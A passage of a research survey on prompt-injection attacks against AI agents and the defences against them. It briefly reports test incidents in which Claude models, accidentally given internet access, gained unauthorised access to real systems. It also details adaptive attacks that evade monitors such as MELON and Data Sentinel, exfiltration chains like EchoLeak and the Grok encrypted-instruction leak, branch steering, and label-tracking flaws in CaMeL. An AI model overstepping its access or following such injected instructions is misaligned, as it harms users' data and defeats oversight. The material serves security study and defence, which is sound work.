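- Gradient-based attacks calculate how small changes to the text would affect the model's output. They need access to the model's internals, and the researchers found them unreliable.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks, with a reward for the ones that work.
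- Search keeps a population of attacks, has a language model vary them and selects the best.
- People write attacks by hand. More than 500 took part in an online competition.

The next table gives the automated results for nine of the defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
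| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% of cases tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect injections | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The benchmark's stock attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Many of the new attacks were not obviously malicious. Some presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. Only reminding the model of the user's task doesn't help against these attacks, because the attacker's step appears to be part of that task. Others imitated messages from the developer. The detectors couldn't flag such text without also flagging a lot of harmless text.

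An attacker who knows how a defence such as MELON works can use that knowledge to evade it. MELON runs the agent once normally, and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON attributes the call to an injection, since the second run didn't include the user's request. The search found attacks that tell the model to ignore the injected instructions if it is summarising, so the second run makes no suspicious call and MELON raises no alarm.

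The tenth defence, Data Sentinel, asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text being checked. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably redirected it. Nasr and colleagues got past this check in every case by redefining the agent's task instead of openly replacing it.

Human attackers succeeded in every scenario the researchers gave them. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 69 against MELON. The researchers also compared human attackers with the automated search on a smaller set of scenarios. People succeeded in all of them and the search succeeded in 69%, although this compares the combined efforts of a crowd with one program.

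The study is strong evidence against claims that these defences reduce attacks to nearly zero, but weaker evidence of how much effort an attack would take. The researchers tested whether a defence could be broken at all. They assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and some of their attacks used the detector's confidence score, which an outsider often can't see. They accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, but they got past combinations of several detectors. None of the 12 defences separates the planner from untrusted text or checks labels, so the study doesn't test the designs in the two preceding sections.

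### Adaptive attacks since then

Developers have since trained models against much stronger attackers. Because defences such as StruQ and MetaSecAlign failed, Nasr and colleagues concluded that training on a fixed set of prepared or weak attacks doesn't protect a model from new ones. GPT-Red instead developed its attacks against models that were being trained to resist them. An early version found a kind of injection that imitates the target model's own reasoning. Such injections worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

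Automated attackers have improved too. GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from a public competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. After practising on a simulation, it also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell also for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

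Anthropic's tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its interactions with models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported results for a stronger version, which Gray Swan had trained on the 40 coding scenarios used in the test. This version had 200 attempts at each scenario. The table covers models that could reason before answering.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | With probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
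|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Fable 5.1's score includes responses from an older model, Opus 4.8. A classifier that looks for dangerous cybersecurity work redirected about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were against that model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so its score may greatly understate its resistance. But users get the whole system, and the classifier exposed them to attacks by redirecting requests to the older model.

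Anthropic considers this test far more favourable to the attacker than real life. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts risk detection. This argument is good for an agent that one company has built for itself but weaker for a popular product, because an attacker can get a copy and practise on it in private, much as GPT-Red practised on the simulated vending machine.

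Results also vary with the kind of task. When agents operated a computer through its screen, an earlier version of Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only 2 of 2,800 attempts. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed the opposite pattern. VentureBeat reports that it resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time on screen-based tasks. The same model withstood 6,000 attempts in the public email challenge that Willison described.

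A newer model isn't always more resistant either. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for quietly reporting, under a reassuring headline, that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking injections. In Anthropic's July browser test without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, compared with 0.93% against Sonnet 5. A company that relies on the model's resistance would have to retest it with every upgrade.

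### The arithmetic of a 95% filter

Suppose a filter stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P(n) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a filter stops 95% of independent attempts, an attacker has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁴) and about a 90% chance in 45 (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). If the filter stops 99.9%, the attacker needs 693 attempts for an even chance, which might deter someone who has to attack one closely watched agent.

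Attempts are rarely independent, though, and this can help the defender. Some scenarios are easy to attack and others very hard, so an attacker who has failed many times is probably facing a hard one. If attempts against Opus 4.6 in the screen-based test had been independent, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would have given the attacker an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and near certainty in 200. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Failed attempts can also alert the defender, who may block the attacker before the next one.

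Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who can learn from each failure. The 1% success rate of stock attacks against Spotlighting greatly understated the risk from an adaptive attack, which succeeded more than 95% of the time. An attacker who has practised elsewhere may need only one attempt on the real target. Wording that works on one person may also work on many others, and Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

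A detector adds less protection when it misses the same attacks as the model behind it. If 5% of attacks get past the model and 5% get past the detector, only 0.25% would get past both, provided that the failures are independent (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). In the stronger Shade test, probes reduced the attack success rate against Opus 5 by about 80%, but against Sonnet 5 by only about 19%. One possible explanation is that the attacks subtle enough to fool Sonnet 5 were mostly ones the probes also missed.

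## Does a leak require all three conditions?

When Willison named the lethal trifecta, he wrote that an attacker can "easily trick" an agent with all three conditions into sending out private data. UT Austin's slides make a different claim that is easy to confuse with his, that an agent without all three can't leak: "Exfiltration needs all three legs; remove any one and the attack dies."

Either claim could be true without the other. A developer who believes the second claim will remove one condition and consider the agent safe from all leaks. Willison gave narrower advice in September 2025, writing that removing one condition is the only reliable way to prevent "that class of attacks", meaning data theft by prompt injection.

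### Five disclosed leaks

Researchers have found the combination in many real products. Willison's list from June 2025 has 17 cases since April 2023, including ones in ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 show how much the conditions can vary between products.

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. The security company Aim Labs found that an attacker could steal this data by sending an employee one email, and called the flaw EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the attack worked:

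1. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's injection detector let it through.
2. It had sections on many workplace topics, so Copilot was likely to retrieve it when the employee asked about one of them.
3. The instructions made Copilot put sensitive information from its context into the address of an image. Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers, but the filter missed one way of writing them.
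4. The employee's browser would load images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and hosted a service that fetches other addresses on request, so the service passed the data to the attacker's server.

The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft patched Copilot and said no customers had been affected. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, also reports no sign that real attackers used the flaw.

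The GitHub leak needed only one connection. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who connects an agent to GitHub's MCP server and asks it to look at the open issues in a public repository, one of which contains instructions hidden by a stranger. In the demonstration, which used repositories the researchers had set up, the agent read the user's private repositories and then opened a public pull request that revealed the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

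Invariant Labs says GitHub can't fix this alone, because the server's code works as intended. It proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, which keeps private repositories out of any session that reads issues in a public one. GitHub (2025) later added a scan for credentials in tool calls that involve public repositories. This closes part of the outbound channel, but the scan doesn't cover other private data, such as salaries.

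Willison describes how Noma Security used a public form for sales enquiries to plant instructions that Salesforce's Agentforce read when an employee asked about the enquiry. The agent then displayed an image whose URL contained the email addresses of sales contacts. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but one had expired, so Noma registered it and received the data. According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, by 8 September 2025 Salesforce had secured the domain again and stopped Agentforce from sending output to untrusted addresses.

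OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that Capsule Security found further leaks through public forms in Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both companies patched them.

The Cline flaw, described earlier, let a malicious issue title expose the coding agent's publishing keys through a cache that an issue-sorting agent shared with a nightly job. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says that the sorting agent's GitHub permissions let it only read the repository and write to issues. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes of Adnan Khan's public disclosure on 9 February 2026, more than five weeks after he reported the flaw privately. While replacing the exposed keys, the developers deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the key they missed to publish a version of Cline that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' computers. That version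 stayed available for about eight hours.

In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) calls the sorting agent the attacker's most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. A later investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker did.

The fifth case exposed users' conversations with Grok, xAI's assistant. In Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026), a user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains encrypted instructions, the key and directions for decrypting them. A filter that only classifies text can't decrypt the instructions, but Grok can run code, so it decrypts them in its own sandbox. The instructions then appear as program output, which Grok treats as more trustworthy than text from a web page, and it sends the user's chat data to the attacker. Adversa AI reported the flaw to xAI in June 2026 and could still reproduce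 it on 19 August. It recommends checking any tool call whose arguments come from fetched or decrypted content, which is a form of taint tracking.

| Case | Untrusted input | Private data | Outbound channel | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | An outsider's email | Anything in Copilot's context | An image loaded through an approved Teams service | Microsoft patched Copilot |
| GitHub MCP server | An issue in a public repository | Private repositories | A public pull request | No complete fix by GitHub; a later scan looks for credentials |
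| Salesforce Agentforce | A public enquiry form | Sales contacts | An image from an expired but approved domain | Salesforce secured the domain and restricted output to trusted addresses |
| Cline | The title of an issue | Publishing keys, reached through a shared cache | Commands with network access | Cline removed the agent, stopped using the cache in publishing jobs and replaced the keys |
| Grok | A web page with encrypted instructions | The user's conversations | A tool with internet access | None by 19 August 2026 |

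All five cases involved all three conditions, but this is weak evidence that every leak does, because researchers look for this pattern. Invariant Labs found the GitHub leak with a scanner built to detect such combinations. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counts four research teams that broke AI agents in about ten days in July 2026. A leak caused by an agent's own mistake is less likely to become public, since no outside researcher has a flaw to report and the company has little reason to announce it.

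Disclosed cases also can't show how often agents leak. Four of the five cases were demonstrations by researchers, and only Cline's is known to have involved a real attacker. Nobody publishes a list of agents that had all three conditions and withstood attack.

The claim that 98% of 100 rated agents combine the conditions doesn't fill this gap because, even if accurate, it measures how many agents are exposed, not how many have leaked data. The figure comes from a security vendor and depends on how that vendor counts each condition. Vendors that rate agents, as Adversa AI does, also sell products to protect them.

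### Leaks that seem to lack a condition

A leak is a transfer of private data to someone who isn't entitled to it, so it requires private data and an outbound channel. Some leaks happen without untrusted input.

An agent can send data to the wrong person even when nobody is attacking it. In Microsoft's example of the quarterly sales figures, Marco asks an honest question, and an agent that answers it reveals figures he isn't supposed to see yet. Blocking emails from strangers wouldn't prevent this. The claim on the UT Austin slides is therefore false if "exfiltration" includes accidental leaks.

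An attacker may also be able to control an agent without giving the model any text. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. According to Constantin, Manifold Security found that any other extension in the same browser could forge the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The attacker only had to start a task, because Anthropic had already written the instructions for it.

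Developers sometimes overlook a source of untrusted input. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) discusses an attack in which the maker of a malicious MCP server hides instructions in a tool's description. The application loads that description into the model's context at the start of the session, before the agent has opened an email or a web page. Most of the defences described earlier assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy.

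Private data is just as easy to overlook. A Grok user's conversation may contain plenty of it, even if the user has never connected a mailbox or a database. EchoLeak could expose a user's whole chat history with Copilot as well as the documents Copilot retrieved.

The outbound channel is often the hardest condition to identify. Neither Copilot nor Agentforce needed a tool for sending messages, because the user's browser sent the data when it displayed the answer. Reading can also be a channel, as when Claude spelled out its user's name by following links. In one of Dongol's examples, an attacker who can see error messages can make the agent try a tool, and a refusal reveals that the user's private settings don't allow it.

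A channel can also be open by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the internet, although the testers had told the models they had no internet access. The models then gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic initially found three such incidents, involving six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. These were break-ins, not leaks of a user's data, but they show that an agent working on its assigned task can do harm through a channel nobody knew about, without an attacker's instructions.

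A leak doesn't require all three conditions to occur in the same session. ChatGPT has a long-term memory that it loads into each new conversation. In the SpAIware attack, which Johann Rehberger reported in 2024, a document or web page made ChatGPT store an instruction in that memory. In later conversations, the instruction made ChatGPT display an image whose address contained the user's messages. If the user typed something private in one of these conversations but never asked ChatGPT to read anything, the conversation would appear to have no untrusted input. Meta's Rule of Two, which applies to one session at a time, catches this only if the developer counts the memory as untrusted. Dongol proves that in a simplified model of SpAIware, withdrawing the image and memory-writing tools whenever the memory is loaded stops the leak.

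The three conditions don't have to be present in a single agent. At Cline, only a shared cache connected the agent that read strangers' text to the job that held the credentials. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar problem when an injection passed from one CaMeL agent to another inside an ordinary request.

The claim that every leak requires all three conditions therefore holds only for data theft that depends on instructions the agent has read from an outsider, and only if the developer counts broadly:

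- Untrusted input includes stored memories and tool descriptions.
- Private data includes the conversation.
- Outbound channels include everything an outsider can observe, such as image requests, page reads and error messages.
- The count covers all the sessions and agents that share data, not each one separately.

The claim follows almost directly from these definitions. An attacker can't instruct an agent that never receives his text, can't steal data the agent can't reach, and can't collect data through effects he can't observe. In practice, it is hard to be sure that a condition is absent. The people who built Copilot, Agentforce and Cline's sorting agent all overlooked a channel or a connection.

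### What an injection adds to a task

Whether the three conditions are enough for a leak depends partly on the definition of a leak. Many useful agents send private data to outsiders because the user wants them to. Dongol, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, proposed a definition that counts only what an injection adds to these intended disclosures.

Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, covers agents that follow a plan. A trusted planner fixes the plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. A monitor, which is ordinary software, then allows or denies each tool call and each read of untrusted content. Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. An agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

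The simplest example is Leaky Summariser. Alice asks for a summary of an email, and the plan has three steps:

1. Look up Alice's account number.
2. Read the email.
3. Show Alice a summary.

The agent also has a tool for fetching web pages, though the plan never uses it. The attacker's email contains an instruction to fetch an address with the account number in it. After step 2, the model follows the instruction and the attacker receives the number. The reference agent never fetches anything, whatever the email contains, so the injection alone causes the leak and the agent isn't relatively secure. Dongol proves that the agent is secure with only the inbox or only the web tool, but leaks when it has both.

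Fenced Summariser is the same agent with a fence, a rule that withdraws certain tools once the agent reads untrusted input. When the agent reads the email, the monitor withdraws the web tool. If the model still tries to fetch the attacker's address, the monitor denies the call and the attacker sees nothing.

The formal definition compares two runs of an agent, r₁ and r₂, in which the user has different secrets, σ₁ and σ₂. Let Act(r) be what the attacker puts into a run and Obs(r) be what he sees. The runs leak the difference between the secrets if:

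Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

For example, the same email might make Leaky Summariser fetch an address ending in 1234 in one run and 5678 in the other. The agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of runs that leaks, there are two runs of the reference agent that leak the same pair of secrets. The attacker must give the same input in both reference runs, but it can differ from the input he gave the real agent.

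Dongol allows for this difference because of cases like Meeting Reply. Alice has told her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The attacker's email doesn't request a meeting but instructs the agent to send the calendar. The agent obeys, which Alice never authorised. But the reference agent would have sent the attacker the same calendar if he had requested a meeting, so Dongol counts the agent as secure against this instruction. Noninterference, the stricter property that FIDES's designers rejected, would forbid the agent to send the calendar even in reply to a genuine request.

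In Reset Code, the same agent also has access to a private password-reset code left over from another task. The attacker tells the agent to include the code in its reply. No meeting request would make the reference agent send that code, so this is a leak. The secure verdict for Meeting Reply therefore applies only to the instruction to send the calendar.

Dongol points out a weakness in the definition. Suppose an agent's task is to tell people whether they have guessed a four-digit PIN correctly. An attacker might need thousands of guesses to find the PIN, but an injection that makes the agent send the whole PIN reveals it at once. The agent that sends the PIN still satisfies relative security, because for any two PINs there is a guess that would distinguish them. It does not satisfy Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, in which the input to the reference agent can't depend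 on the secret.

Relative security also doesn't establish whether the plan itself discloses too much. A developer has to check that separately, but can do so without considering injections. If the reference agent reveals at most Alice's calendar, a relatively secure agent with the same plan and monitor also reveals at most her calendar.

These examples show that the three conditions don't always make a leak possible. Meeting Reply has all three at once and obeys the attacker, who learns nothing he couldn't have learned by asking. An agent whose monitor requires the user to approve the exact text of each message is a stronger counterexample, because injected messages can't make it leak to an attacker who sees only what it sends and in what order. FIDES can also have all three conditions and still block the calls that would leak data. Willison's warning applies best to agents in which nothing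 outside the model checks each action.

"Easily" is also now too strong for some agents that use newer models, such as the email assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts. PlanTERS assumes the worst case, in which the attacker chooses which texts the model obeys and when. Its verdict on Leaky Summariser therefore means that the design doesn't prevent a leak. It doesn't show how likely a particular model is to obey the email.

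### Where the fence has to go

Dongol tests whether withdrawing an agent's message-sending tool before it reads anything secret prevents a leak. The agent's plan includes a lock, a step that removes the tool for the rest of the run. The lock's position in the plan determines what an attacker can steal through an injection.

| Agent | Order of steps | What an attacker can get |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | Read the email, read the secret, lock | The secret, if the model obeys just before the lock |
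| Middle Fence | Read the email, lock, read the secret | Anything already in the agent's memory |
| Early Fence | Lock, then read the email | Nothing |

Middle Fence can still leak private data. It blocks sending before the agent reads the secret, but after it reads the untrusted email. The agent may already have private data from an earlier session, which it can send between reading the email and reaching the lock. Only a lock before the first untrusted read prevents this.

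Relative security comes from research on computer processors, where the right place for a barrier is different from that in AI agents. To save time, processors guess which instructions a program will need next and run them early, and the Spectre and Meltdown attacks exploited this to steal data. The leaking instruction is already in the program, so programmers can put a barrier just before it. In an AI agent, an injection adds a new action, which the model may take at any point after reading the injected text.

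It also matters when the agent gets its tools back. In another example, an agent works through a series of reports and emails. It loses the sending tool when it reads an email and regains it with the next report. The email is still in the model's context, so the model can follow instructions in it and send the new report to the attacker. The agent is secure if it starts a new session with an empty context before regaining the tool. This supports Meta's one-way switch, which never turns external communication back on within a session.

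### The fence theorem

Dongol proves that a fence makes an agent relatively secure for every plan. With a fence, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection can call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. The result holds no matter which texts the model treats as instructions. Dongol produced the proofs with the help of Claude Code and verified them in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

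The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no injected instructions to follow, so both agents do the same thing. After that read, whenever the real agent attempts an injected call, the monitor denies it and the reference agent waits, and then both take the next step of the plan. The attacker sees the same messages from both, in the same order.

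The theorem depends on several assumptions about the attack:

- Each injection causes a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. An injected call can include any secret the agent has, but the decision to make the call can't depend on a secret or on whether the monitor denied an earlier call.
- The attacker sees what the agent sends and in what order, but not exactly when. The result extends to attackers who can see the timing if the order of the plan's steps doesn't depend on secrets.
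- The run eventually ends. For an agent that runs forever, the model must not go on obeying injections forever.

The first assumption excludes an attack that Dongol calls Poisoned Variable. The plan reads a secret and an email, then sends the email's text back to its sender. Without making any tool calls, an injection replaces the stored text of the email with the secret. The plan then sends the secret to the sender, using a tool that the fence has to leave available. A fence works again if it also covers reads and the system discards any changes an injection makes to stored data.

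The theorem also assumes that the developer has built the rest of the system correctly. Every tool call and every untrusted read must go through the monitor, and a trusted program must run the plan. Attackers must not be able to see refusals or write to sources the system trusts, so a calendar that accepts strangers' invitations doesn't qualify as trusted. Displaying an answer must have no effect that an outsider can observe. Copilot and Agentforce violated this assumption when they displayed images, so a fence that withdrew only their tools would have left that channel open.

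PlanTERS's largest gap is the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses every call. Such an agent has no fixed plan, so there is no reference agent to compare it with. A fence could still help if it closed every outbound channel, because an attacker would then see nothing the agent did after reading the attacker's text, but Dongol doesn't prove this.

In his model of the GitHub leak, the agent follows a fixed plan: read the private data, read the issue and show the user a summary. A fence that withdraws the pull-request tool when the agent reads the issue stops the leak without interfering with that plan. But a user who asks an agent to deal with open issues may want it to fix the bugs and open a pull request, and the fence would block that pull request too.

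Relative security doesn't measure how much less an agent can do because of its monitor, since the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the same tools. A monitor that denied every call would pass the test, although the agent could do almost nothing. Developers therefore have to measure separately how many tasks a monitored agent can still complete.

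## How attackers get around separated designs

Keeping the planner away from untrusted text stops an attacker from adding actions to an agent's plan, but the attacker can still exploit the actions already in it. They can corrupt the values those actions use, steer the agent onto a harmful branch of the plan, or learn secrets from which branch it takes. They can also attack things the design assumes are trustworthy, such as tool descriptions.

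### Corrupted values

An attacker who corrupts a quarantined model's answer can make the agent give a false summary or pay the wrong account without departing from its plan. Garby and colleagues tested how often this matters on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their agent, Randori, runs in LLMbda, a small programming language they designed for agents that track labels. They paired 16 user tasks with nine attacker goals. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs an action that the plan for the user's task would never contain. For example, a plan to summarise recent transactions would not include sending money. Keeping the planner away from untrusted text generally stops these attacks without labels. In the other 47 pairs, the plan may already contain the action the attacker wants, so the attacker may only have to change a value.

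Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models. Both times, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with their own payment request. Randori's planner is allowed to endorse such a file in advance. Without that permission, the attack fails, but the agent can't pay a legitimate bill from a file either.

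CaMeL's designers saw the same attack in their own tests and placed it outside their threat model. Garby and colleagues consider it a limit of information flow control in general. A label can record that a stranger could have written a bill, but not whether the bill is genuine. A defender can block every payment that depends on a file a stranger could have written, or ask the user to check each one.

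A program can also use corrupted values to select actions. In one banking task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs with CaMeL's policies turned off, the planner wrote a program that read the instructions and called whichever tool each one required. The attacker could choose the agent's actions by editing the file, even though the planner never read it. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

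If the quarantined model sees private data, a corrupted answer can leak it. In one of Dongol's examples, the model reads the user's notes alongside the attacker's email and quotes the notes in an answer, which the plan then sends to the attacker. CaMeL-style tags prevent this however the quarantined model behaves, because the monitor blocks anything derived from the notes, including the reply an uncorrupted model would have written. If the attacker can see what the monitor blocked, the notes still leak.

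### Branch steering

The risk grows when a plan has many branches, as in CaMeL-NOVA, Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. As the plan runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. Another query checks whether the description meets a condition, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and the interpreter takes the matching branch.

An attacker who controls part of the screen can make the vision model give a false answer, and so decide which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They developed two attacks that use advertisements:

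- A fake cookie notice. Most plans for using the web include a step that looks for cookie notices and clicks them away. The attacker makes an advertisement look like one, and the agent's click takes it to the attacker's website. The advertisement can link to a harmless site first, which gets it past a check on the link.
- Altered pixels. The attacker calculates small changes to an advertisement's pixels that make the vision model return false coordinates with a plausible explanation. The model doesn't return the coordinates of the advertisement itself, which a check would flag. An advertiser could use this to send agents to its own product pages.

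They also tested two ways of cross-checking the vision model. One compares the model's answers with the page's underlying code, and the other uses independent models to check whether the answers look right.

| Attack | No cross-check | Check against the page's code | Check by independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake cookie notice in a static advertisement | Succeeds | Fails, because the code marks the frame as an advertisement | Hard to catch without also rejecting real notices |
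| Fake cookie notice in an HTML5 advertisement | Succeeds | Succeeds, because the attacker can replace that mark | Hard to catch without also rejecting real notices |
| Altered pixels | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds, even with settings that cause many false alarms |

These tests assume an attacker who knows the user's task and can roughly predict the plan. Predicting a cookie step is easy, and one false answer is enough to exploit it. Steering an agent through a bank transfer would take several false answers that fit a much more specific plan. Foerster and colleagues also left out CaMeL's policies, because a policy can't determine a click's effect from the click alone. The same click might open a preview on one page and submit a payment on another.

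*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on a larger benchmark, STEER-Bench. Attacks succeeded against CaMeL-NOVA in 87.8% of 74 cases, compared with 90.5% for an ordinary agent. Separating the planner gave almost no protection against attacks that used the plan's own branches.

### COBRA's limits on each branch

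Zingrillo and colleagues built COBRA to limit what an agent can do on each branch:

1. The planner writes a branching program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved.
2. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a trusted model adds limits to each branch. They specify which sites and tools the agent may use there and which values it may send.
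3. The interpreter runs the program and takes branches according to what the vision model reports.
4. Ordinary software checks every web request and MCP call against the current branch's limits. When the agent moves to another branch, the old permissions expire.

COBRA checks web requests because they show what a click does. A false screen can still send the agent down the wrong branch, but the agent can then make only the web requests that branch allows. If the user leaves out a critical value, such as a delivery address, COBRA is meant to ask for it before starting, and it did so in 20 of 22 such cases.

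COBRA's check is stronger when it has a sitemap, which is a list of a site's operations. Suppose the user wants to comment on an issue in GitLab, a service that hosts code, and an injection tries to add an access key to one of the user's projects. With a sitemap, COBRA can allow the comment and block the key. Without one, it checks only which site receives the request, so it allows both.

| Test | Attacks | Blocked by COBRA |
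|---|---|---|
| STEER-Bench | 199 | 199 |
| WASP (attacks through web pages), without sitemaps | 19 | 5 |
| WASP, with sitemaps | 19 | 19 |
| MCPTox (poisoned tool descriptions) | 1,223 | 1,210 |

On STEER-Bench, COBRA kept 97% of CaMeL-NOVA's task completion rate when there were no attacks. When the researchers turned off the protection that each group of attacks targeted, 174 of the 199 attacks succeeded, so the attacks were real tests of those protections. But the same team wrote the benchmark and the defence. The limits also come from a language model, which can get them wrong. When the researchers compared them with limits written by hand in 30 cases, 28 were right, one was too strict and one allowed an unauthorised action.

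Zingrillo and colleagues list several attacks that COBRA can't stop:

- It doesn't check whether a branch's condition is true, or how many times the agent repeats a permitted request.
- It can't judge the meaning of free text. Two further WASP attacks depended on what an otherwise permitted message said.
- It can't check a value that never appears in a request. If a shop's checkout request lists the items but not the total, the agent has to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement could show a false one.
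- It doesn't cover other channels, such as an email program's own connection or a program that writes directly to the computer's files.

### Secrets revealed by choices

Branches can also leak secrets, even when every message the agent sends contains only public data. In Dongol's example Tagged Branch, the plan asks a quarantined model a question and sends the attacker 1 or 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public, so both messages pass the tag check. But the model can also see the user's private notes, and an injection can make its answer depend on them. The attacker can then infer something about the notes from the number it receives. Explicit secrecy, the property that FIDES enforces, allows this leak because the agent never copies private data into a message.

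An attacker who learns one bit from each yes-or-no answer needs 20 answers to learn a six-digit passcode, which has a million possible values (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9). If the attacker can also distinguish a third outcome, such as no reply, 13 answers are enough. A 2,000-character document, at eight bits per character, would take 16,000 yes-or-no answers. Limiting each answer to one bit therefore works well for documents, but it protects a passcode only if the system also limits how many answers the attacker can observe. One answer is enough if the secret is a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a company plans to sell itself.

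A defence can itself create a choice that leaks private data. Suppose a monitor lets an agent fetch a newsletter but blocks requests to the attacker's address. An injection can tell the agent to fetch the newsletter if a secret digit is 0 and the attacker's address otherwise. If the attacker can see whether a request went out, he learns whether the digit is 0.

Attackers can also learn secrets from timing. Dongol describes an agent whose monitor lets it send only the exact reply its user has approved. An injection makes the agent try to send a secret just before that reply. If the secret is identical to the approved reply, the monitor allows it and the reply goes out one step early. An attacker who can time the reply then learns that the secret matches it.

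Dongol's example models CaMeL's normal mode, in which tags follow only the data. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to prevent leaks like Tagged Branch by also tagging values with the conditions that control them, but Dongol leaves that mode to future work.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss a leak even when it does track conditions. It refuses to send an email inside a branch that depends on a secret bank balance. But a program can first use the balance to set a variable and then decide whether to send the email by checking that variable. Their example adapts one that J. S. Fenton published in 1974, and works roughly like this:

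```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("yes")
```

If the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and gets a secret label. The program then skips the line that would change `rich`, so CaMeL never updates the label on `rich`. `rich` stays true and public, so the email goes out. If the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. The email therefore reveals whether the balance is above the threshold, although CaMeL treats the decision to send it as public.

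An attacker can't insert this program directly, because CaMeL's planner never reads the attacker's text. The planner would have to write something similar by itself, or the user would have to paste the attacker's instructions into the request. Peters-Gill and colleagues say that multi-CaMeL has the same flaw because it extends CaMeL's interpreter.

CaMeL's error handling creates a larger leak. When a program fails, CaMeL lets the planner try again. Whether a policy blocked the program can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. The retry loop runs outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels, and each attempt starts with clean labels, so an adaptive program could extract a whole secret one bit at a time. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce this risk, but without a formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into text makes CaMeL treat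 the value as trusted.

### What LLMbda proves

LLMbda prevents these flaws by labelling every value and every model conversation. It stops any program that tries to change a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. Garby and colleagues say CaMeL misses a label because it lacks this kind of check.

They prove a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent runs. The proof compares two sets of inputs that differ only in their secrets. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of everything an observer could see in the two cases, and let div be the probability that a run never finishes, for instance because a check stops it. Then:

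Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

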